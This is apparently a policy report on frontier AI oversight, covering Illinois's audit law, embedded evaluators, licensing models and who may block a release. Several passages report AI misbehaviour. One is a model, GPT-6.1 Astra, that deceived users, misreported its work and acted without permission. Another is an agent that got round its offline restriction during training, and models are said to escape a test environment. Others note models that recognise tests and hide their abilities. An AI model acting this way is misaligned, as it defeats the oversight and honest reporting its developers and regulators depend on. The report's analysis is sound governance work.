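Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of their compliance with its AI safety law every year. Governor Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement goes beyond similar laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate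 Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in it. According to Carahsoft, a supplier of software to governments, the report goes to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, and a summary and redacted version must be published within 30 days.

An Illinois official can therefore learn about a failure without relying on the developer's account. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The published summary may matter more than the penalties, because customers, insurers and other states will be able to read it.

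The Act takes effect in January 2027, but its audit and safety-framework requirements don't start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois developers will therefore need auditors a year before California must open its register.

The White House accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has no such legal duty behind it. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and broadly welcomes it. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the planned review by a board committee could have real effects, because directors can order management to fix a problem. But the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to make the directors act.

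| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What the auditor examines | Who receives the findings | What must follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | The developer, if it wants an assessment | A model's risks | The law requires no report on the developer to the state | Nothing, though a court may consider the audit |
| AB 1405 (California) | Whoever commissions the audit, usually the developer | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law | The developer | Nothing |
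| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | Compliance with the Act | Two state authorities, and the public in redacted form | Nothing automatic, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
| White House accord | The developer | Compliance with the accord | The company, including a board committee if it meets its aim | Nothing that outsiders can enforce |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, for now | Models in training, decisions and staff | Anthropic, and the public to some extent | Anthropic decides |

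The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which two House members released in June 2026, would create a more centralised scheme in which CAISI licenses the private organisations that audit large developers. These auditors would check compliance with the Act and assess how well developers reduce the risks described in their frameworks, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would occur twice a year.

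This scheme has an advantage over a simple register because CAISI could refuse to license an incompetent auditor. But the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which might displace the Illinois audits. In July, two of its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It keeps independent audits and varies duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act has become law.

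### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company all year, unlike an annual auditor, who sees what the company shows it over a few weeks. Anthropic announced the first large arrangement for embedded evaluation in September 2026, with the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*.

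Faculty's staff will both test models and safeguards and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that they will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to Anthropic's staff. This could help with the problem of models recognising tests, because someone who has followed a model's training can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour when the company uses it internally.

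The evaluators can also report incidents and inform the public, but Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standards yet for their access or reporting. Without such standards, whether the evaluators may publish an embarrassing finding presumably depends on the contract. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so the evaluators can advise against a release but have no stated power to prevent one.

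OpenAI has agreements with four research organisations, but according to Von Arx, these organisations cannot read the company's internal messages. This limits an audit more than an evaluation, because a tester can measure a model's hacking skills without reading messages, while messages may be the only evidence that managers ignored a warning.

However, evaluators who share offices and deadlines with a developer's staff may come to adopt their view of which risks are acceptable. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks face the same problem, and regulators sometimes move them between banks to limit it. AI developers might resist this practice because evaluators would carry valuable secrets from one competitor to another.

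### Conflicts of interest and too few auditors

In every arrangement in the table, the developer chooses or can choose the auditor. An auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on the result. Accenture also deploys technology for corporate and government clients, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI developer. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a favorable report is accurate or lenient, though this is not evidence that Faculty will hide anything.

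The best evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

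In the long term, Anthropic wants state or pooled funds to pay embedded evaluators, which resembles part of the Gujarat experiment. It says that no settled funding model exists yet, and it is also discussing pilots with non-profit groups, including METR, that would use their own money. But the Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that central payment would be enough by itself. It is also harder to repeat a measurement on a model than on a chimney, because the developer may have changed the model since the first test.

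Accreditation, as in SB 813 and the draft federal Act, lets an agency reject auditors who lack expertise and remove those who misrepresent their findings or hide conflicts of interest. The agency can do less about an honest auditor who gives a client the benefit of the doubt too often, because each decision may be defensible on its own.

AB 1405 also restricts the people who carry out audits. They may not have worked for the developer on the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months, and they may not discuss a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards. The legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can negotiate a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. A longer bar would better protect independence but might discourage scarce specialists from becoming auditors.

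The shortage of assessors means that the same names recur. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues for a network of private verifiers and gives METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as examples. The first two are also among OpenAI's four assessors. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, prefers private verifiers to a single licensing body because he thinks the risks are too varied for one agency and that a single body would concentrate too much power. But with so few verifiers, a private network could concentrate influence in much the same way.

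Business groups draw a different conclusion from the shortage. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. It also warned that a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality. A supporter of the bill answered that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Financial auditors developed their standards through practice, but they had much longer than AI auditors are likely to get. For now, a register that requires auditors to publish their methods would at least let buyers compare auditors.

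AB 1405 partly remedies this by making it easier for accountants to enter the field. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the law's independence requirements, and their state board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long checked whether companies' controls work, so they could competently examine access logs or incident reports, but they would need specialists to judge a test of biological weapons knowledge. The number of such specialists is likely to limit evaluations more than audits, which is another reason to keep the two jobs separate.

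Rotation is common in financial auditing. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, so that the partner does not grow too close to the company. A frontier developer could similarly change auditors, but only a handful of organisations are qualified, so it might soon have to reappoint the first one. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, and may miss problems that its predecessor would have noticed.

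Making auditors liable for careless work would give them a financial reason to be strict. Investors can sometimes sue accountants over misleading accounts. Someone harmed by an AI model would find it harder to sue the auditor, because they probably never saw the audit report, let alone relied on it. Under AB 1405 a bad auditor risks removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, but the law does not specify compensation for victims. The judgment-proof problem is also extreme for a small non-profit auditor, which could pay almost nothing towards the damage from a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance might help, but high premiums would drive some of the few qualified auditors out of the field.

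Public testing avoids the payment problem because the developer is not the tester's client. A government institute could repeat a sample of private evaluators' tests, much as the Gujarat regulator repeated pollution readings. The draft federal Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is a quarter of the average $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend on embedded evaluation. CAISI could still check a useful sample, but customers and other regulators will not learn when a private evaluator has misjudged a model unless CAISI can publish its results.

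## Licensing development and deployment

A licensing law would require a developer to get an authority's permission before releasing a model. Under the audit laws passed so far, a developer may release its model even if an audit shows that the developer has ignored its own safety framework.

### What makes a rule a licence

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A company that needs a licence must show that it meets the requirements before it acts, whereas under an ordinary rule it may act until an authority shows that it has done something wrong. The authority can also attach conditions to the licence, such as limits on who may use a product, and revoke the licence if the holder breaks them.

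The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the law only bans the release of dangerous models, the developer can release this one, because nobody can prove that it is dangerous. Under a licensing law, the developer has to prove that the model is safe, so the authority can refuse the licence.

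*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from registration by how much work the authority does beforehand. Officials review an application and deliberate before granting a licence. Registration is closer to a formality that shows the government who is active, so that officials can monitor them and respond if something goes wrong.

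A scheme's name can be misleading. American law calls permission to sell a pesticide "registration", although the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the product's risks and benefits before granting it. It is better to classify schemes by whether officials can refuse a complete application because they think the activity is too dangerous.

### Five degrees of control

The table arranges the main options from weakest to strongest, according to how often a developer needs consent and how early.

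| Option | When the developer may go ahead | What the authority decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Once it has filed its details | Nothing | New York's RAISE Act; registration of American arms makers |
| Notification with a waiting period | When the period ends without an objection | Whether to object | American clinical trials of new drugs |
| Licence for the developer | With any model, once the company has its licence | Whether the company is fit to do the work | Banking |
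| Licence for each deployment | After approval of that model or use | Whether the model is safe enough | Sale of new drugs; China's filing, in practice |
| Licence for each large training run | After approval of the plan | Whether the plan and safeguards are good enough | Construction permits for nuclear reactors |

The order is only a rough guide, because a strict company licence could be more restrictive than an easy test for each model. Governments also combine the options. An American arms maker, for example, must register with the State Department and then apply for export licences, because registration alone gives it no right to export.

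If an authority has too few staff, a waiting period allows some models to be released unexamined, because developers can go ahead once the period ends unless the authority has objected. A licensing requirement instead delays safe models, because developers can't release them until the authority approves.

Two American proposals from 2023 would have licensed companies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models. To qualify, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks, report incidents and accept audits. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so such a rule would probably have missed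 it.

Neither proposal became law, and the federal government still has no general licensing law for frontier models. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to voluntarily provide early access to their models, an arrangement that otherwise resembles notification with a waiting period. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order rules out interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, though some critics think an informal system exists anyway.

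### New York's registration and China's filing

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its registration section, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), resembles a licensing law because it bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The law has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

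But the details the section lists for the statement, such as names, addresses and contacts, are about the company, not the safety of its models. A private company must also list anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially, and pays a share of the state's costs. The section does not let officials refuse a complete statement because they think a model is unsafe, or revoke one. New York has therefore chosen registration, the weakest option in the table, although the duty to register starts as early as development.

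The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the large-developer class. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state may also take enforcement action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

New York could learn much more about models than developers must disclose on the registration form. A new university centre at Binghamton will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office review developers' safety frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also write rules, so it could presumably ask for more information on the form. But the office could not withhold registration even if the centre found a model dangerous.

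China's system is almost the reverse, because its written rules look weaker than its practice. On paper, they mostly require registration. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Separate rules on algorithm filing give a provider ten working days after launch to submit its documents, and require officials to accept a complete set within 30 working days.

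In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has treated filing as a condition of public launch. Its local offices examine the provider's assessment and test the service, and the provider waits for a filing number before launching. The filing is in effect a licence for each deployment. The regulator counted 302 generative AI services that had completed filings by the end of 2024, so an authority can evidently process hundreds of applications.

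Those 302 filings are weaker evidence about frontier safety because the checks mostly concern prohibited content and reveal little about whether a model could hack into a bank. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Under these rules, Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market but have no authority over internal deployment. New York's law does cover internal use, but it doesn't let officials make decisions about it.

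### Licences to deploy and to develop

Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known proposal to license frontier models. A developer would need a deployment licence to release a new frontier model widely, and would keep the licence only as long as it met a set of safety standards. The standards would require the developer to assess the model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, and monitor it after release. The developer might release the model freely, release it with extra safeguards, or withhold it, depending on the assessed risk.

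They also suggest a development licence, for three reasons. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Developers let employees and hired testers use models early, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a developer may never release a model but instead use it to invent things to sell. To get the licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

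The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the argument for a development licence. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so a licence for wide release would not have covered it. A development licence could have set conditions for the test environment from which the models escaped. Inspectors might still have missed the weakness, since OpenAI's own engineers apparently did.

Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seem inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing the models available then might burden developers more than the risk justified. The evidence of possible large-scale harm is stronger now, given what Britain's AI Security Institute found when it tested Mythos Preview. It is harder to say that weaker measures are inadequate, because most are new.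 The audits in Illinois, for example, do not start until 2028.

Developers have supported licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it to the US Senate in May 2023, and several of the researchers behind the Anderljung proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Microsoft also suggested licensing the data centres that host large models. That would give an authority a second place to check for compliance, because an unlicensed developer would need a data centre operator willing to risk its own licence.

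### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to industries where governments already require permission. American regulators use broadly similar steps for drugs, aircraft and reactors.

| Stage | New drug | New aircraft | Nuclear reactor | Frontier model, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building or testing | Notice 30 days before the first human trial | Experimental certificate before test flights | Construction permit | Development licence |
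| Before general use | Approval to sell the drug for stated uses | Approval of the design, then a certificate for each aircraft | Operating licence | Deployment licence |
| After a change | Further approval for important changes | New approval for major design changes | Amendment of the licence | Unsettled |
| After serious problems | Withdrawal of approval | Grounding of the fleet | Order to shut down | Withdrawal, if the developer still holds the only copies |

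Drug companies test first on a few dozen people and later on hundreds or thousands, and they need good results at each stage before they go on. This approach would also suit frontier AI, where a developer could move from internal use to trusted partners and then to the public, with a check at each step. The special certificate for experimental aircraft is another useful model. It lets engineers fly an unproven design under restrictions, because they can't learn whether it is safe without flying it.

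Controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins suggest how to regulate model weights. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess certain pathogens or toxins to register, undergo security checks, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Possessing these materials is dangerous even if the laboratory never sells anything, and the same is true of possessing a model that thieves could copy.

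The nuclear precedent fits less well. American companies traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, so a company could spend years on construction before it knew whether it would be allowed to run the plant. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which lists in advance the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. Frontier developers would like similar certainty before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but an authority could hardly promise it, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

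Drug trials also produce better evidence than model tests. Researchers give the drug to patients with the illness it is meant to treat and see what happens. Patients do not behave differently to get the drug approved, while a model might do so to get itself approved.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a licence does not guarantee safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI authority would depend even more on the developer's knowledge. After the second crash, regulators around the world could ground the aircraft within days because airlines knew where every one was, but no authority could withdraw every copy of an AI model whose weights are public.

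### No agreed test and no fixed use

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examine the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under what they call "approval regulation", a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government decides whether to grant a licence partly on the results. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, since a developer may change a model every few weeks and other companies build on it. The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can give reliable odds, and they may spread from one system to others. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation in the future, and think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

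Guha and colleagues also argue that an authority cannot imitate in tests all the ways people will use a frontier model, because developers train these models for no particular task. Crash tests work because engineers know what car crashes are like and can imitate them. Licensing does work for AI when the use is narrow. The FDA, for example, approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024.

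One reply is that the authority doesn't need to approve every use. It could leave a model's legal or medical advice to existing regulators and test only whether the model has a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Drug regulators accept something similar, since the FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses but doctors may prescribe it for others. This makes the authority's job manageable, though the authority will still miss any danger it did not think to test for.

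A single agreed test may not be necessary either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in safety cases, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. A developer might argue that its model cannot help with biological weapons because it lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but its safeguards prevent misuse. Safety cases suit licensing because the applicant already bears the burden of proof. But they are hard for officials to assess, because officials must find flaws in an argument written by people who know the model better than they do.

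Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, which suit ordinary supervision better than licensing. Under supervision, an official who thinks a developer has applied a principle badly can ask for changes while the business continues. If a licensing authority refuses permission because a model is not "safe and secure", the developer may lose months of revenue over a phrase that two experts would interpret differently. A licensing authority would therefore need fairly specific criteria from the start, at least for refusals.

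A more radical approach is to license each use separately. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an authority score every deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The authority would approve a deployment only if every score reached the minimum for that country and sector. The certificate would expire, and the authority could revoke it after an incident. A hospital, for example, would know whether it may use a particular system for a particular purpose.

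The scheme would suit a hospital's diagnostic software better than a chatbot that millions of people use for many different tasks. Frontier models go into thousands of products, and each would need its own certificate. Criminals would not apply for one. The scoring is also flawed, because Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but his rule is to reject systems that score too low. A more dangerous system would therefore be more likely to pass unless the authority reversed the scale. This is easy to fix, but it shows that such proposals are at an early stage.

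Updates are a practical problem for any licence. A fix for a security hole should not have to wait for approval, but an update that makes a model much better at hacking probably should. The FDA has begun to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, and the first approval covers them, though not a switch to a different group of patients. An AI authority could let developers strengthen safeguards without approval and require a new application when a model's dangerous capabilities increase. The developer would have to test every significant update to know which rule applied.

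Guha and colleagues also question whether a licence would address the real source of danger. They found that ChatGPT and Wikipedia gave broadly similar pointers on how to start a pandemic, and they suggested that laboratories and suppliers might be better targets for regulation. Their comparison is old for this field. The argument is also weaker for hacking, because a model can carry out an attack itself and the attacker needs no laboratory.

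### Delay, competition and concentrated power

Approval can be slow. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found a median FDA review time of 2.8 years for new drugs between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but the researchers thought this was partly because the agency had accepted less evidence. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues measured, the computing power used for notable models would increase three- to fourfold in 10 months. A model that had to wait that long would often be outdated before its release.

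Delay can also reduce safety. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. If officials had taken 10 months to approve that, the weaknesses would have remained, and another developer's model might have found them first. A licensing law could reduce this problem by setting short deadlines or allowing limited use during the review. Guha and colleagues suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision, before any licensing law takes effect. Sandbox pilots in financial technology helped regulators write rules and talk to the industry.

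Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting up a dedicated agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. Legislators who may want licensing later therefore have reason to hire and train testers now. Anderljung and colleagues also call for early investment in standards and tests.

Guha and colleagues expect evasion to be a serious problem. Published methods and free software let people build capable models without permission, and developers abroad may ignore an American licence. Evasion is less of a problem at the frontier, because training there still takes very large numbers of chips, which are difficult to hide. But as the computing power needed for a given ability falls, an authority must either license more and smaller models or leave some dangerous ones unlicensed.

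Licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors. Guha and colleagues use the drug industry as an example of high barriers to entry. A study of 63 new medicines found that the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion, but most of that money goes on research and trials, and companies would have to do much of this work even if regulators did not require it. Research on licensed occupations has mixed results. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in them, while studies of some health professions found that the quality of service improved.

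The barrier that licensing created for frontier AI developers would depend on the law's scope. Companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can probably afford an application. A university laboratory or a small company adapting an open model might not be able to. Stanford HAI warns that a burdensome system could impede useful safety research. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Legislators could also exempt research, as New York's RAISE Act does for qualifying academic work at accredited colleges in the state.

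Ball objects more broadly that a single licensing body would concentrate too much power. He accepts that Mythos has shown leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work, but he worries that both the AI industry and groups hostile to AI would put political pressure on such a body. An agency captured by the industry might approve its friends' models and delay their rivals', while one under pressure from AI's opponents might approve almost nothing. Either agency would control who could use the most powerful tools in the economy.

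Anderljung and colleagues share the fear of capture and list several precautions. The authority could consult a wide range of groups when it writes rules, rely on independent experts, move its staff between roles, and make them wait before taking jobs with developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists similar precautions and adds protections against the state, including oversight boards, limits on how officials may use the information they collect, and clauses that make powers expire. It proposes these safeguards for a body that would give early warnings of danger. A body that could also refuse permission would need the safeguards more, and developers would need a right to appeal to a court.

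Such precautions would help against a dishonest official but less against an elected government that wants to use the power for its own ends, because the government appoints the head of the agency and can often replace the oversight board. This is the most serious part of Ball's objection, and the history of drug regulation is not a full answer to it. A government gains little political advantage from choosing which company may sell a blood-pressure pill, but it could gain more from choosing which company may release a model that can write propaganda or attack an opponent's computers.

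Power is also concentrated without a licensing body, since Anthropic alone decided at first which companies could use Mythos. Ball could fairly reply that Anthropic controls only its own models, whereas an agency could block any developer's models. But under his alternative of openness, government testing and private verifiers, a developer could still release a model that every tester and verifier had judged too dangerous to release.

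### How the costs of mistakes decide the matter

Any licensing authority will sometimes approve an unsafe model and sometimes refuse a safe one. Much depends on how harmful each mistake is, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers apply to release 100 models, of which 5 are unsafe. The authority's test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

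On average the test catches 4 of the 5 unsafe models and wrongly flags 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. The authority blocks these 13.5 models, only about 30 per cent of which are unsafe. It allows the other 86.5, including one unsafe model, or about 1.2 per cent. Without the test, 5 per cent of released models would have been unsafe.

A critic could say that the authority is wrong about most of the models it blocks. A supporter could say that it prevents four out of five disasters. Both are right, so the error rates alone do not decide whether licensing is worthwhile. Let *H* be the average cost of releasing an unsafe model and *D* the average cost of blocking a safe one. Ignoring other costs for now, licensing is better than letting every model through if:

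4 × H > 9.5 × D

For licensing to be worthwhile, an unsafe release must therefore cost at least 2.4 times as much as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal costs $50 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, the average unsafe model would have to do more than about $120 million of damage. An attack on a power grid could easily do that much, but a chatbot that gives rude answers probably wouldn't.

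Delay changes the result considerably, because every applicant has to wait, including those that pass. If waiting costs $20 million per model, the 100 applicants lose $2 billion. The average unsafe model would then have to cause about $620 million of damage for licensing to be worth its cost. In this example, the authority would do more good by halving the waiting time than by eliminating wrong refusals.

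The share of unsafe models among the applicants matters just as much. The next table varies only that share, using the same test and leaving out the losses from waiting.

| Unsafe models among 100 applicants | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Share of blocked models that are unsafe | Licensing pays if *H* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% | 12.4 × D |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 2.4 × D |
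| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% | 0.5 × D |

If an authority used an imperfect test to examine every chatbot, most of the ones it blocked would be harmless. If a good coverage threshold first picked out the models most likely to be dangerous, most refusals based on the same test would be correct. This supports Anderljung and colleagues' view that only the riskiest activities should need a licence.

The example optimistically assumes that the test is equally good every time. If some models recognise the test and hide what they can do, it might catch only 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. Three unsafe models would then get through instead of one, each with an official licence that could make customers less careful. Repeated applications also make the test less reliable. If a developer may submit the same unsafe model three times, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is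 49 per cent (1 − 0.8^3). The authority should therefore require a real change to the model before testing it again.

Officials also have their own reasons to prefer refusing a safe model to approving an unsafe one. If a model they approved causes a disaster, the public will know who licensed it, whereas few people will ever learn what a refused model could have done. Suppose officials respond by making the test stricter, so that it catches 95 per cent of unsafe models but wrongly flags 30 per cent of safe ones. They stop another 0.75 unsafe models on average but block 19 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does at least 25 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That could easily be true for a model that could cause a pandemic, but it would not be true for most models.

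The comparison so far is between licensing and no control at all, which overstates the benefit of licensing. Some developers would hold back an unsafe model without a licensing rule, because they fear lawsuits or because an auditor has warned them. If they held back two of the four unsafe models that the test catches, licensing would have half the benefit and nearly the same costs.

The damage from an unsafe release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose an unsafe model causes $200 million of damage on average if it is hosted and $2 billion if its weights are public. With the $20 million cost of waiting, licensing would be worth its cost for open releases but not for hosted ones. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction. It prioritizes a prompt response for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and wants tests and capability thresholds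 before deployment for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. A hosted model that could do irreversible damage within hours would belong in the same category as open models.

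## Authority to block, delay or withdraw a model

Unless a law requires a licence, the developer decides whether and when to release a model. This is still the normal arrangement in the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters. Officials can override a developer's decision only if they have the legal power to do so, although a developer may also agree to a request.

### When the developer decides

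On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. In internal tests, the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes by misreporting what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

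Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The persistence that makes a model useful for long tasks can apparently also make it more likely to exceed its authorisation, so OpenAI could not simply remove the fault and keep everything else.

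Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, senior managers decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI cited its own tests as evidence for shelving the model, and its public explanation mentioned no outside check. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but the institute had no say in either release.

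The decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. OpenAI gave up a planned product, and announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers. But the company also set the standard that the model failed to meet, and it could have set a lower one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released Astra in early September, while classing its cyber capabilities as critical. Both decisions may have been right, since a developer can restrict access to a model's hacking skills more easily than it can correct a model that misreports its own work, but outsiders have little means of judging.

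A developer that shelves a release still has the model. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns but expects to train the same base further and build later GPT-6 models from it.

The best argument for leaving such decisions to developers is that they can act quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An outside authority would first have had to learn of the incident. But a developer's ability to act quickly doesn't help if it sees the problem and chooses to go ahead.

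### Thirty days of early access

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the American government early access to covered frontier models, those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability. In the Federal Register text, the access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so it may end well before the public can use the model. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

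Developers may also work with the government to choose those partners. The order gives officials no power to object, extend the 30 days or attach conditions to a release if they dislike what they find.

Section 3(c) goes further and rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 preserves. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. A department with a suitable statute could therefore still demand a licence, and a developer could not rely on section 3(c) to stop it. The Commerce Department demanded one ten days after President Trump signed the order.

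### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most advanced public model in June 2026. It was built on Mythos 5, a version with stronger cyber capabilities. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

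American citizens and lawful residents could legally have kept using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check every customer's nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

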